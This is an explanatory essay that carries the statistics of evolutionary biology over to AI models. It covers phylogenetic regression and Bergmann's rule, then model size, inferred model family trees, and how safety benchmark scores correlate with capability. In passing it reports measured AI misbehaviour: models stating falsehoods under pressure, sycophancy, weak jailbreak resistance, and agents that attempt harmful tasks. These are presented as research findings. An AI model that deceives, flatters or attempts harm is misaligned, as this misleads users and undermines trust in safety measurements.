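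An ordinary regression on the four species gives a slope of 0.72. The correlation across species is 0.96 and just significant (P = 0.04), but the correlation between the contrasts is 0.90 and not significant (P = 0.10). Nearly three quarters of the sum of products comes from the single comparison between the pairs, and the comparison between A and B goes in the opposite direction.

### Phylogenetic regression and Pagel's λ

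Most biologists now do the same job with phylogenetic regression, or PGLS. The model is

y = Xβ + ε, with ε ~ Normal(0, σ²V)

Here y lists the trait values, X holds the predictors, β the coefficients to estimate, and ε the errors. Ordinary regression assumes that the errors are independent. PGLS lets them covary, and the matrix V records by how much. Under Brownian motion, the entry for two species is the length of the path they shared before they split. For the four species it is

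| V | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

A and B shared 3 of their 5 units of history, so their errors have a correlation of 0.6. The estimate is

β = (XᵀV⁻¹X)⁻¹ XᵀV⁻¹y

which gives a slope of 0.64, the same as the contrasts. This is no coincidence, as *Independent contrasts and PGLS regression estimators are equivalent* (2012) proves for Brownian motion in general.

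V gives close relatives less weight. When PGLS estimates the average mass of the four species, A and B count for 21% each and C and D for 29% each. Lewis (2024) says in lecture slides that close relatives act more like a single point and that a species with no near relatives has more influence on the line.

PGLS also makes it easy to correct for size and ancestry together. Mundry (2014), in *Statistical Issues and Assumptions of Phylogenetic Generalized Least Squares*, describes it as a linear regression that has one or more predictors and allows the residuals to depend on ancestry. X can include both body mass and temperature while V accounts for ancestry, as in Fröhlich and colleagues' regressions for beaks and legs.

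Not every trait follows the family tree as closely as Brownian motion implies. Pagel's λ, named after the biologist Mark Pagel, adjusts for this by multiplying every entry of V off the diagonal:

V_ij becomes λ·V_ij for i ≠ j

PGLS treats the species as independent at λ = 0, which makes it ordinary regression, and takes full account of their shared ancestry at λ = 1. In the four-species example, the slope is 0.72 at λ = 0, 0.69 at λ = 0.5 and 0.64 at λ = 1. With enough species, the biologist can estimate λ by taking the value that makes the data most probable.

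Freckleton, Harvey and Pagel recommend estimating λ routinely. They found significant dependence on ancestry in 60% of the traits they tested, and a further 16% of tests were inconclusive, mostly because the trees were small. Garland et al. report a figure above 90% for studies of at least 20 species. Ancestry therefore matters for most traits, but biologists should check it for each one.

λ also has an awkward property. Boettiger (2013), in *Is it time to retire Pagel's lambda?*, imagines two researchers who study the same group, one of whom has missed several species that look almost identical to their sisters. Adding the missing species can raise λ sharply, although the evolutionary process is the same. So λ describes a particular sample of species as much as the trait, and two studies of one trait can reasonably report different values.

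### When the ordinary and phylogenetic results disagree

Accounting for ancestry removed a significant correlation in the lizards, but it can also produce one. Across 3,561 mammal species from 26 orders, body mass is not significantly correlated with latitude under conventional methods. When the analysis accounts for ancestry, the correlation is highly significant and in the direction of Bergmann's rule.

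This can happen because mammals differ enormously in size for reasons unrelated to climate. Suppose, with invented figures, that mass rises by 0.3% per degree of latitude among otherwise similar species, a slope of 0.003 in natural-log units. Suppose also that log mass has a standard deviation of 3 across all mammals and latitude one of 15 degrees. Even with 3,561 species, the standard error of an ordinary regression is

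3 / (15 × √3561) = 0.0034

which is larger than the slope itself. Now compare each species only with its close relatives. If log mass varies around the relatives' average with a standard deviation of 0.5, and latitude with one of 8 degrees, the standard error falls to 0.001 and the slope is easy to detect. The ordinary regression misses it because a bat and an elephant at the same latitude differ so much.

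A biologist who runs both analyses can get any of four results.

| Ordinary regression | Phylogenetic regression | Usual interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| significant | significant | The trend holds across the whole sample and among close relatives. |
| significant | not significant | A few large groups differ, and their many members make this look like many pieces of evidence. |
| not significant | significant | Close relatives follow the trend, but differences between groups hide it. |
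| not significant | not significant | There is no trend, or the data are too few to show one. |

The lizards belong in the second row and the mammals in the third. The result in the third row fits Bergmann's rule particularly well, because Bergmann made his prediction for animals that are otherwise similar, and close relatives come closest to that.

The second row is the hardest to interpret. Garland et al. point out that diet often varies little within a group and a lot between groups. Such a predictor leaves few independent comparisons, so a phylogenetic analysis may miss a real effect. A study would also fall in the second row if its P value were 0.04 in one analysis and 0.06 in the other, although the two estimates might be almost the same. It therefore helps to compare the two slopes and their uncertainties before looking at the labels.

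The mammal result isn't settled either. *Global latitudinal gradients and the evolution of body size* analysed 2,305 land mammals with phylogenetic models and found no significant effect of latitude on mass (P = 0.11). Its best estimate was a rise of about 0.2% per degree, with a 95% interval from a fall of 0.1% to a rise of 0.4%, which is consistent with a small effect in Bergmann's direction. The models also accounted for each species' geographic range and the variation in temperature, so their estimate isn't quite comparable to a correlation between latitude and mass.

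### The answer depends on which animals are compared

Even a significant trend across all mammals could come from a few groups. Gohli and Voje (2016), in *An interspecific assessment of Bergmann's rule in 22 mammalian families*, tested 1,871 species, one family at a time. They replaced Brownian motion with an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, in which a trait still wanders at random but is also pulled towards an optimum. For a trait y the model is

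dy = −α·(y − θ)·dt + σ·dB

where θ is the optimum, α the strength of the pull and σ·dB the random part. Gohli and Voje let the optimum for log body mass depend on climate, so that Bergmann's rule becomes a claim about θ. The half-life, ln(2)/α, is the time a species takes to evolve half the distance to a new optimum. A long half-life means that ancestry still shows in the trait, and in 18 of the 22 families it was more than half the length of the family tree.

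Gohli and Voje tried three predictors in each family (temperature, median latitude and maximum latitude), which made 66 models. Only five were clearly better than a model with none of these predictors. Three of those five were for pocket gophers, whose mass falls by about 3% for each degree of latitude, the opposite of Bergmann's rule. They suspect that soil is responsible, since pocket gophers live underground and larger species tend to occur where the soil is dry and brittle.

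The other two were for Old World monkeys, in which maximum latitude explained only 8% of the variation, and canids, the dog family, in which temperature explained 23%. The estimated half-life for canids was more than ten times the length of the tree, so body mass showed no real tendency to move towards the supposed optimum. One such result in 66 attempts could also easily be chance.

Small samples might explain why so few families showed the pattern. The families had 85 species on average, and a slope estimated from 85 species has a standard error about six times as large as one estimated from 3,561, if all else is equal. But if most families followed the rule weakly, most of their estimated slopes would still show body mass falling as temperature rises. In Gohli and Voje's results, body mass falls with temperature in 11 families and rises in the other 11, the even split expected by chance.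 This count is only rough evidence because many of the slopes are very uncertain, but it makes a weak rule shared by most families less likely.

In rodents, the relationship between temperature and body mass can depend on how broad a group is compared. Alhajeri and Steppan (2016) studied 1,315 rodent species and found that precipitation predicted body mass, while temperature did not. In a database with over 86% of all described rodents, the main influence on size was variation in how green the vegetation is. But Roycroft (2019) found that temperature was strongly correlated with mass among 31 related Australian species, as Bergmann's rule predicts. Mass was also correlated with several other climate variables in this group, and species in moister regions were larger than those in arid ones. Temperature may therefore affect mass in these species, or it may be a proxy for food and water.

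Some of the disagreement comes from the unit of analysis. Stanchak and Santana (2018) note that many studies divide a map into squares, average the body sizes of all the species in each square, and correlate the averages with latitude or temperature. These studies tend to support Bergmann's rule in the land mammals of North America and Eurasia, while the few studies that use phylogenetic methods have more ambiguous results. Using squares can make a sample look much larger than it is, because a widespread species is counted in every square it occupies.

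In *Seeing the forest for the trees*, Diniz-Filho, Bini and colleagues (2007) had data on 386 map squares but only 19 species, the native land carnivores of western Europe. They also analysed the species directly, and found that ancestry alone accounted for 64% of the variation in body size, and climate and vegetation alone for 5.3%. Another 16.6% could be due to either, because related carnivores tend to live in similar environments.

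Because of that overlap, correcting for ancestry can hide a real effect of climate. If a lineage moved north long ago, grew larger in the cold and passed on both its size and its range, then its descendants are alike partly because of climate, and it would be wrong to credit the whole resemblance to ancestry. In these carnivores, the environment's share of the variation could be as low as 5% or as high as 22%, and choosing between those figures requires an argument about history as well as the regression.

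### Temperature and size within a species

Another way to avoid the problem is to compare members of the same species. In *No general relationship between mass and temperature in endothermic species*, Riemer, Guralnick and White (2018) used museum records of 273,901 birds and mammals from 952 species. For each species, they correlated the animals' masses with the average temperature where and when each was collected.

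The correlation between temperature and mass was not significant in 79% of species. It was significantly negative, as the rule predicts, in 14% and significantly positive in 7%. The average correlation was −0.05, and temperature explained less than a tenth of the variation in mass in 87% of species. The average was closer to zero in mammals (−0.006) than in birds (−0.065). Leaving out migratory birds, whose home climate is hard to define, made little difference.

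Earlier reviews had been more favourable to the rule. *Is Bergmann's Rule Valid for Mammals?* (2000) collected published studies and found that size increased with latitude in 78 of 110 species, or 71%. Riemer and colleagues suggest that researchers may have published supportive results more often, although earlier checks had found no sign of this. The two findings are also partly compatible. Among the species in which Riemer and colleagues found a significant correlation, two thirds followed the rule, which is close to 71%. Counting the species that follow the rule can favour it even if the typical effect is tiny. The museum data suggest that temperature has a slight average effect on size within species and poorly predicts how size varies in any particular one.

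These results don't test Bergmann's original prediction, which was about differences between species. The journal's reviewers also asked for a test of it. Riemer and colleagues replied that this needed a separate paper, partly because collectors don't sample each species evenly across its range and partly because biologists disagree about which groups count as "closely related".

### What phylogenetic methods need

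Felsenstein acknowledged that a biologist using independent contrasts needs the shape of the family tree, the lengths of its branches and a believable model of how traits change. Some reviewers of his paper found this "rather nihilistic" and asked for a simple method that worked without a detailed tree, but he replied that he did not have one.

As the best substitute, he suggested comparing pairs of close relatives, such as two seals, two whales and two bats, and counting how often the larger member also has more of the other trait. This requires only that no two pairs share a branch of the tree. With five pairs, the one-tailed probability that all agree by chance is 1 in 32. However, the method discards at least half the data and tests only the direction of a relationship.

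Evolutionary trees are estimates, and errors in them can affect the correlations calculated with them. Symonds (2002), in *The effects of topological inaccuracy in evolutionary trees*, introduced errors into simulated trees and found that errors near the tips, where the most recent splits are, distorted the correlations more than errors near the root. The lizard study of 12 species reversed an earlier conclusion partly because biologists had since revised the lizards' tree.

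Measurement errors also matter most for close relatives. The difference between two species on branches of length 0.01 has an expected standard deviation of √0.02, or 0.14. A measurement error that adds 0.1 to this difference adds 0.7 to the standardised contrast. The same error adds only 0.05 to the contrast between A and B in the four-species example. Garland et al. therefore recommend including the uncertainty of each species' value where researchers have estimated it.

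The assumed model of evolution can be wrong too. If a trait adapts to its surroundings almost at once, ancestry has no lasting effect on it, and ordinary regression is the better choice. Felsenstein allowed for this case but doubted that it was common. Estimating λ helps, since it can take any value between the two extremes, but it doesn't correct other errors in the model. For example, body temperature in lizards and snakes can't evolve much above 42 °C, so a lineage near that limit is more likely to cool than to warm. Under Brownian motion, both changes would be equally likely.

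No statistical model can make up for a difference that arose only once. Bats are the only mammals with powered flight, which evolved once, in their common ancestor. A biologist who wants to know whether flight affects lifespan can measure hundreds of bats, but still has only one origin of flight to study. Even a significant result could not be credited to flight without separate reasons to rule out the other distinctive traits that bats inherited from that ancestor. Adding more bat species would make the average for bats more precise, but only further origins of flight in other mammals would provide more independent comparisons. A training method that only one AI developer uses raises the same difficulty, however many models the developer releases.

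## What counts as size and kinship among AI models?

To apply these methods to AI models, a researcher needs to measure each model's size and how closely the models are related. A biologist can weigh a bird and trace its ancestry through its DNA. AI models have at least four plausible measures of size, which can rank the same models in different orders, and developers often keep the figures secret. Kinship is even less clear, because a model can inherit traits from several others.

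### Total and active parameters

A conventional language model uses all its parameters to process each token (a word or part of a word), so a single parameter count describes its size. A mixture-of-experts model splits many of its parameters into groups, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so its size can be measured by total or active parameters. DeepSeek (2026) lists 671 billion parameters for its V3.2 model, of which 37 billion are active for each token. V3.2 is therefore almost ten times as large as a conventional 70-billion-parameter model by the total count, but about half as large by the active count.

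Sources differ even on the total. NVIDIA's web page *DeepSeek-V3.2* gives 685 billion for the same model. The extra 14 billion are probably in a module that predicts several tokens at once, which some counts leave out. This difference is only 2%, whereas counting total rather than active parameters changes the size by a factor of 18.

Total parameters limit how much a model can store, and active parameters determine how much calculation goes into each token. The total seems the better measure of size if safe behaviour depends mainly on what a model knows, such as which chemicals are dangerous together, but the active count may be better if it depends more on working through a request. A researcher who doesn't know which applies can run the comparison with both.

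### Training compute

Parameter counts ignore how much text a model learned from. Training compute takes this into account, and a standard estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Making the prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For a mixture-of-experts model, only the active parameters are counted.

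| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small conventional model | 8 billion | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Large conventional model | 70 billion | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

The two conventional models differ almost ninefold in size but by only 17% in training compute, because the smaller one was trained on 7.5 times as much text. The figures for DeepSeek V3, an earlier relative of V3.2, come from *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025). *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses more detailed formulas and gets a similar result, 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations. That implies about 2.5 million hours of processor time, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. Using total parameters in the simple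 formula would give 6.0 × 10²⁵ operations, far too many.

The formula covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pretraining made up 90% to 99% of training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act, and pretraining compute was then a reasonable guide to capability. Developers now depend much more on later training and on distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another. A small distilled model also benefits from the compute used to train the model it learned from, but the formula doesn't count that compute.

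### Capability scores

A capability score measures what a model can do instead of what went into making it. Its main difficulty is that old and new models have rarely taken the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, had 1,324 results for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They placed models and benchmarks on one scale by fitting

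score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α·(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, and α how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 one of 2.65. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and an α of 3, they would score 23% and 88%.

A single capability score can't describe everything a model does. Anthropic's Claude models did better than their capability score predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while some of Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. Adjusting safety scores for capability will therefore leave some differences between developers.

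Capability also differs from the other measures in being a mediator between size and safety. Extra parameters and training make a model more capable, so adjusting for capability removes part of the effect of size on safety. It also removes some of the effect of release date, since newer models are more capable for other reasons too.

### Why the measures drift apart

Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computing. To measure how fast, Ho and colleagues had to deal with a confound of their own, because training compute and training methods had improved together. They assumed that

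capability = k·log(compute) + b

where k is the gain from more compute and b reflects the quality of the methods. They estimated k within three families of Llama models, whose members share a training recipe, and then used it to calculate b for other models. This resembles estimating a scaling exponent within groups of animals before comparing the groups. They excluded distilled models because of the hidden compute from their teachers.

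The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of

e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

At that rate, a model is as capable as one trained two years earlier with 36 times as much compute.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain, with a range of 1 to 50. The estimate of k rests on only twelve models, all from Meta. The Llama 2 family alone gives a fourfold gain per year and the Llama 3.1 family alone gives a twentyfold gain, and Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference. The pace may also change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best capability score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024, so a correction based on older models may not suit newer ones.

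Later stages of training widen the gap further. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text before those stages begin. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's finding that three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its o3 but scored lower, 137 to 149. The test settings differed between models, so small differences in score may mean little, but pretraining alone clearly doesn't determine capability.

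### When developers don't publish the size

Developers of closed models seldom publish parameter counts or training compute, and outside estimates can be far off. Kaplan writes that public estimates of the compute used for Claude models have typically been too high, and that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations. In a reply on a forum thread about this disclosure (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov lowered a guess for the active parameter count of the Claude Opus 4 models from 650 billion to about 450 billion.

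Errors that mostly go in one direction can bias a trend. In an invented example, open-weight models average 10^24 operations and a safety score of 50, while closed models average 10^25.5 operations and a score of 65. The score therefore rises by 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute. If outside estimates put the closed models at 10^26 operations, about three times too high, the apparent rise is only 7.5 points.

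Leaving closed models out avoids the guesswork but changes the sample. If the largest models are mostly closed, the remaining ones cover a narrower range of sizes, which weakens the correlation even when the slope stays the same. When the spread of log size shrinks to a fraction u of its original value, a correlation of r becomes

r·u / √(1 − r² + r²·u²)

so halving the spread lowers a correlation of 0.5 to 0.28.

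In the hospital-robot study, Nakao and Takemoto had sizes only for open-weight models, so nobody can say how much of the large gap in violation rates between open-weight and proprietary models comes from size. Capability scores are available for many proprietary models, but adjusting for them compares models of similar capability, not similar size.

### Building a family tree from outputs

Kinship is only partly documented, because developers of open-weight models often name the model they started from but closed developers rarely do. In *PhyloLM*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri infer kinship from the text that models write. In their analogy to genetics, the genes are 128 short passages from mathematical texts, each cut off partway. They had every model continue each passage 32 times. Models divide text into tokens differently, so Yax and colleagues compared only the first four characters of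 each continuation.

The similarity of two models is

S = Σ p₁·p₂ / √(Σ p₁² · Σ p₂²)

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each model's continuations that begin in a particular way, and the sums run over all beginnings and passages. The distance between them is −log S. For example, suppose one model continues a passage with "the" 80% of the time and "one" 20% of the time, and another does so 60% and 40% of the time. Their similarity on this passage is 0.94 and their distance 0.06. A third model that writes "the" only 10% of the time and "one" otherwise is at a distance of 1.06 from the first.

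Neighbour joining, a standard algorithm from genetics, then turns the distances into a tree. It repeatedly joins the two models that are closest to each other after adjusting for how far each is from all the others.

For five descendants of the Mistral 7B model whose ancestry was public, this method recovered the exact family tree. Across 111 open and 45 closed models, the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom families formed clear clusters, but OPT, Pythia and Falcon models were more mixed. Yax and colleagues point out that OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models were all trained on versions of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages.

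The method has two problems that biologists seldom face. First, the sample can include ancestors that are still in use, such as Mistral 7B, but the algorithm places every model at the tip of a branch. Second, chat services add hidden text to each prompt, so their models continue a slightly different passage from models that receive the prompt alone. Yax and colleagues therefore drew separate trees for models they could reach only through chat.

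### Do related models fail together?

If related models make the same mistakes, a researcher who tests ten of them has fewer than ten independent results. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how often each of the 703 pairs among 38 models chose the same wrong answer on ten benchmarks. They tested whether the similarity of the models' writing on unrelated prompts could predict these shared mistakes.

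Their measure of similarity uses file compression. When two texts share patterns, a program can compress them together into little more space than one of them needs. If x and y are the texts and size(xy) is the compressed size of both together, the distance is

[size(xy) − smaller of size(x) and size(y)] / larger of size(x) and size(y)

Two texts of 100 bytes each that compress together to 150 bytes have a distance of 0.5. Tieman and Markou then shuffled the characters in every text and measured the distances again, which let them remove the part of each distance due only to text length and character frequencies.

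Models that were further apart by this measure shared fewer wrong answers. The average partial correlation was −0.216, with a 95% interval from −0.309 to −0.122, after adjustment for capability and for how similar the texts were in meaning. The effect was modest but had the same direction on all ten benchmarks. Each model belongs to 37 pairs, so the pairs are not independent. Tieman and Markou therefore estimated the uncertainty for each benchmark by resampling whole models, and the correlation was clearly different from zero on four of them.

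They also calculated PhyloLM distances for the 30 models that were still available. With capability held fixed, these distances barely correlated with shared mistakes (0.017, with an interval from −0.040 to 0.073). After they removed each model's typical level from the data, PhyloLM distance correlated weakly in the expected direction (−0.086), but it added nothing once they included their own measure.

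Ancestry may still matter for shared mistakes. Tieman and Markou could reach the models only through chat, so the first four characters were mostly the opening of a reply, which may have little to do with ancestry. PhyloLM distances also depended heavily on the prompts. The distances from two sets of prompts had a rank correlation of only 0.60. And the mistakes were wrong answers to test questions, so we don't know whether the same pairs would share unsafe answers.

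### Models with more than one parent

Using a tree means assuming that lineages stay separate once they split. This is mostly true of birds and mammals, but AI developers often mix lineages. Many train models on the same web pages or on text from a competitor's model, or merge the parameters of several models into one. Tieman and Markou suspect that shared data, similar methods and distillation explain why the 38 models they studied, from 20 providers, were so alike.

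One of those models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, has two parents. DeepSeek started from one of Meta's Llama models and trained it on text from its own R1. Suppose, for illustration, that the errors of the distilled model have a correlation of 0.5 with those of each parent, and that the parents are unrelated. The covariance matrix V for a regression is then

| V | Distilled model | Llama | R1 |
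|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled model | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Llama | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| R1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

No tree can produce this matrix. If two species on a tree are each other's closest relatives, both split from a third at the same time and share the same amount of history with it. Among any three species, the two smallest off-diagonal entries must therefore be equal, but here they are 0 and 0.5.

However, the regression needs only a valid covariance matrix, not a tree. With this matrix, an estimate of the three models' average safety score gives half the weight to each parent and none to the distilled model, so the three models provide as much information as two independent ones. A researcher who treated the distilled model as a relative of Llama alone would count the three as 2.33 independent models.

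PhyloLM similarities could fill such a matrix directly, since the formula for S always produces a valid one. A regression for safety scores would then be

safety = a + b·log(size) + c·date + ε, with ε ~ Normal(0, σ²·[λS + (1 − λ)I])

where S now stands for the whole table of similarities and I is a matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. As in phylogenetic regression, λ comes from the data and near-copies get less weight, which would make the uncertainty of b and c more realistic.

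Nobody appears to have published such a regression for safety scores. Yax and colleagues used their similarities to predict results on six benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. They predicted each family's scores from those of the other families, and the predictions had an average correlation of 0.68 with the true scores. Similar models thus tend to have similar scores, which is when ignoring kinship does harm. But Yax and colleagues did not examine how similarity changes the evidence for an effect of size.

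Biologists can build a tree from DNA and then study body size separately, but PhyloLM infers kinship from models' outputs, which size affects. Its Llama models cluster by size as well as by version. A regression that uses these output similarities would therefore treat some of the resemblance between models of equal size as kinship, leaving less information for estimating b. A matrix based on documented ancestry would avoid this problem but have gaps for closed models.

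A simpler matrix uses only family names. Every pair of models within a family gets the same positive entry, and all other pairs get zero. This leaves out shared web data and distillation between companies, so a study that uses it will probably still overcount its independent models.

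## How closely do safety scores follow capability and compute across all models?

When researchers analyse all models together, some safety scores rise almost in step with capability, some fall, and others show little relation to it. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made the first broad comparison in *Safetywashing*. They worried that a developer could train a more capable model and present its higher safety scores as progress on safety, which they called safetywashing. Their models date from 2023 and 2024 and are now outdated, but later studies still address the same question.

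### A capability score from twelve tests

Ren and colleagues gave 26 chat models twelve capability tests, on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled each test to mean 0 and variance 1, so that no test counted for more just because its scores were more spread out. They then found the first principal component, the weighted sum of the twelve scores that varies most from model to model:

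capability = B·w, where w maximises the variance of B·w and Σw² = 1

Here B is the table of rescaled scores, with one row per model and one column per test, and w is the list of weights. If models that do well on one test also do well on the others, the weights are all positive and similar, and the result is close to a simple average. This score accounted for 70.8% of the variance in the twelve tests and ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

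Ren and colleagues then oriented every safety test so that a higher score meant a safer model, and calculated each test's rank correlation with the capability score. They did the same with training compute for the 21 models whose compute was public or could be estimated from parameter and training token counts. A selection of their results shows how much the correlations varied between tests.

| Test | What earns a higher score | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
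|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | understanding long texts | +0.89 | +0.92 |
| ETHICS | recognising what is morally acceptable | +0.82 | +0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | +0.81 | +0.83 |
| Discrim-Eval | treating groups alike in decisions | +0.33 | +0.34 |
| CrowS-Pairs | avoiding social stereotypes | +0.29 | +0.03 |
| Human jailbreaks | resisting prompts written to bypass safeguards | −0.31 | −0.15 |
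| MACHIAVELLI | behaving ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| Sycophancy | not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| WMDP biosecurity | lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 | −0.91 |

For comparison, pairs of the twelve capability tests correlated at 0.675 on average. ETHICS and TruthfulQA therefore rank models much as another capability test would. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests they examined largely track capability.

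The compute column adds less evidence than it seems to, because compute and capability are closely correlated. Their rank correlation was 0.965 among base models, which have had no chat training, and similarly high among chat models. By the formula for correlated predictors, separating their effects on safety scores would take about 15 times as many models as it would if they were uncorrelated (1/(1 − 0.965²)).

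### Knowing what is right and tending to do it

ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise the right answer to a moral question, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure how a model tends to behave. A model can identify flattery as wrong and still flatter, so the two kinds of score need not move together, and in these data they moved in opposite directions. WMDP also tests knowledge, but wrong answers raise the score, so its strong negative correlation is close to automatic. Ren and colleagues offer the distinction between knowledge and behaviour as a possible explanation, but warn against using it to guess a test's correlation without measuring it.

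*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures factual accuracy and honesty separately in the same models. It checks what a model believes about a fact and whether the model will state something false under pressure. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of +0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. A test that scored only whether statements were true would mix the two.

The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of topic. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. One common measure, the Brier score, splits into two parts:

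Brier score = calibration error + average of p·(1 − p)

where p is the share of answers that are right at each level of confidence, and lower is better. Suppose one model is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, while another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24, because the second part rewards accuracy. In the chat models that Ren and colleagues tested, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.955, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated at only 0.20.

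Bias tests have a similar problem. In one question from the BBQ test, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to know. A biased model might say John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 tests and found that the ranking of models by BBQ accuracy was more like their rankings on reasoning tests than on other bias tests. They note that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result reported in recent commercial releases.

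Their study also supports the broader pattern with newer models. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour tended to correlate more strongly with capability tests than with other tests of the same concept. The correlation with capability was strongly negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour.

Recent tests that measure behaviour directly often show little relation between safety and capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and a model's rating on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. (Ren and colleagues had classed an earlier version of the same rating as a test of alignment, which shows how loose these labels are.) In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which applies human rights to everyday situations, GPT-6.1-sol scored 1.06 points above Kimi-K2.6 on capability, but its average score for avoiding harm was barely higher.

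### What a pooled correlation can show

A pooled correlation is enough to answer the question Ren and colleagues asked. If ETHICS scores have a 0.82 correlation with capability, a developer's next, more capable model will probably score higher even if the developer does nothing new about safety. That prediction doesn't require knowing why the two are correlated.

The trend across all models is much weaker evidence about what size does, partly because it ignores which models are related. Eight of the 26 chat models belong to one series, Qwen1.5, including four of the six least capable. Any trait particular to that series, such as how readily its models agree with users, therefore has a large influence on the low end of the trend. Including related models also makes the estimates less certain. If the 26 models were independent, the 95% interval for MACHIAVELLI's correlation of −0.50 would run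 from about −0.74 to −0.14. If they provided only as much information as 13 independent models, it would run from −0.82 to +0.07, and the trend could be due to chance.

Desai and colleagues handle this better. Their models come from 31 families, and they calculated intervals by repeatedly drawing whole families at random instead of single models. The intervals therefore reflect the resemblance between models in the same family, although the correlations still pool all the models.

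The correlation also doesn't account for when models were released. In the data of Ren and colleagues, Llama 3 8B has a capability score of 1.10, almost the same as the 1.21 of Llama 2 70B, a model from the previous generation that is nearly nine times larger. So the capability score reflects considerable progress in methods as well as size. If Meta also changed its safety training between the two generations, that change affects the correlation between capability and safety. Desai and colleagues found their main results both in models from before October 2024 and in models from after it, so the pattern doesn't come only from comparing old models with new ones. However, each half still covers a long period in a fast-changing field.

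### Holding capability fixed answers a different question

It may seem natural to correct for all this by adding the capability score to a regression of safety on size. But capability is partly a mediator between size and safety. In symbols,

safety = p·capability + q·size
capability = k·size + m·date

The total effect of size on safety is q + p·k, but the regression that includes capability estimates only q, the effect of size at fixed capability. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model ten times larger is 1 unit more capable (k = 1), each unit of capability adds 5 points of safety (p = 5), and the extra size at the same capability lowers safety by 2 points (q = −2). The larger model is then 3 points safer, but the regression estimates the effect of size as −2 points.

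Both numbers are correct. A developer deciding whether to train a larger model needs the 3-point gain, because the larger model will also be more capable. The 2-point loss matters to a buyer choosing between two equally capable models of different sizes. Adjusting for capability also makes sense when checking for safetywashing, where the question is whether a developer has done more for safety than its models' general ability would predict.

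The adjusted figure can be wrong even as an estimate of q. When two models are equally capable but one is much larger, the smaller one is often newer and was trained with better methods. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of six each year. On that trend, a model trained with ten times the compute of an equally capable one would be about 1.3 years older (ln 10 / ln 6). If better safety training raises scores by 8 points a year, the larger model would score about 10 points lower because of its age alone. An analyst who adjusted for capability but not for date would wrongly attribute those 10 points to scale.

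Adjusting for capability can create a link between size and age that was absent from the original sample. Suppose a developer releases models of every size on the same day each year. Size and release date are then uncorrelated, so date does not bias a simple regression on size. But once the analyst holds capability fixed, the regression compares large old models with small new ones, and date biases the result.

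### Models that are safe because they fail

Some tests give a safe score to a model that tries to do harm and can't. For an AI agent, which carries out tasks instead of only answering questions,

harm rate = share of harmful tasks attempted × share of attempts that succeed

Suppose a weak agent attempts 90% of harmful tasks and succeeds at 20% of those, while a strong agent attempts 30% and succeeds at 90%. Their harm rates are 18% and 27%, so the weak agent looks safer even though it is three times as willing to do harm. A test that counts only successful harm can therefore show safety falling as capability rises, even if willingness to do harm falls too. In AgentHarm, a widely used agent test, "a failed harmful attempt counts as safe", as Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety, or Just Capability?*.

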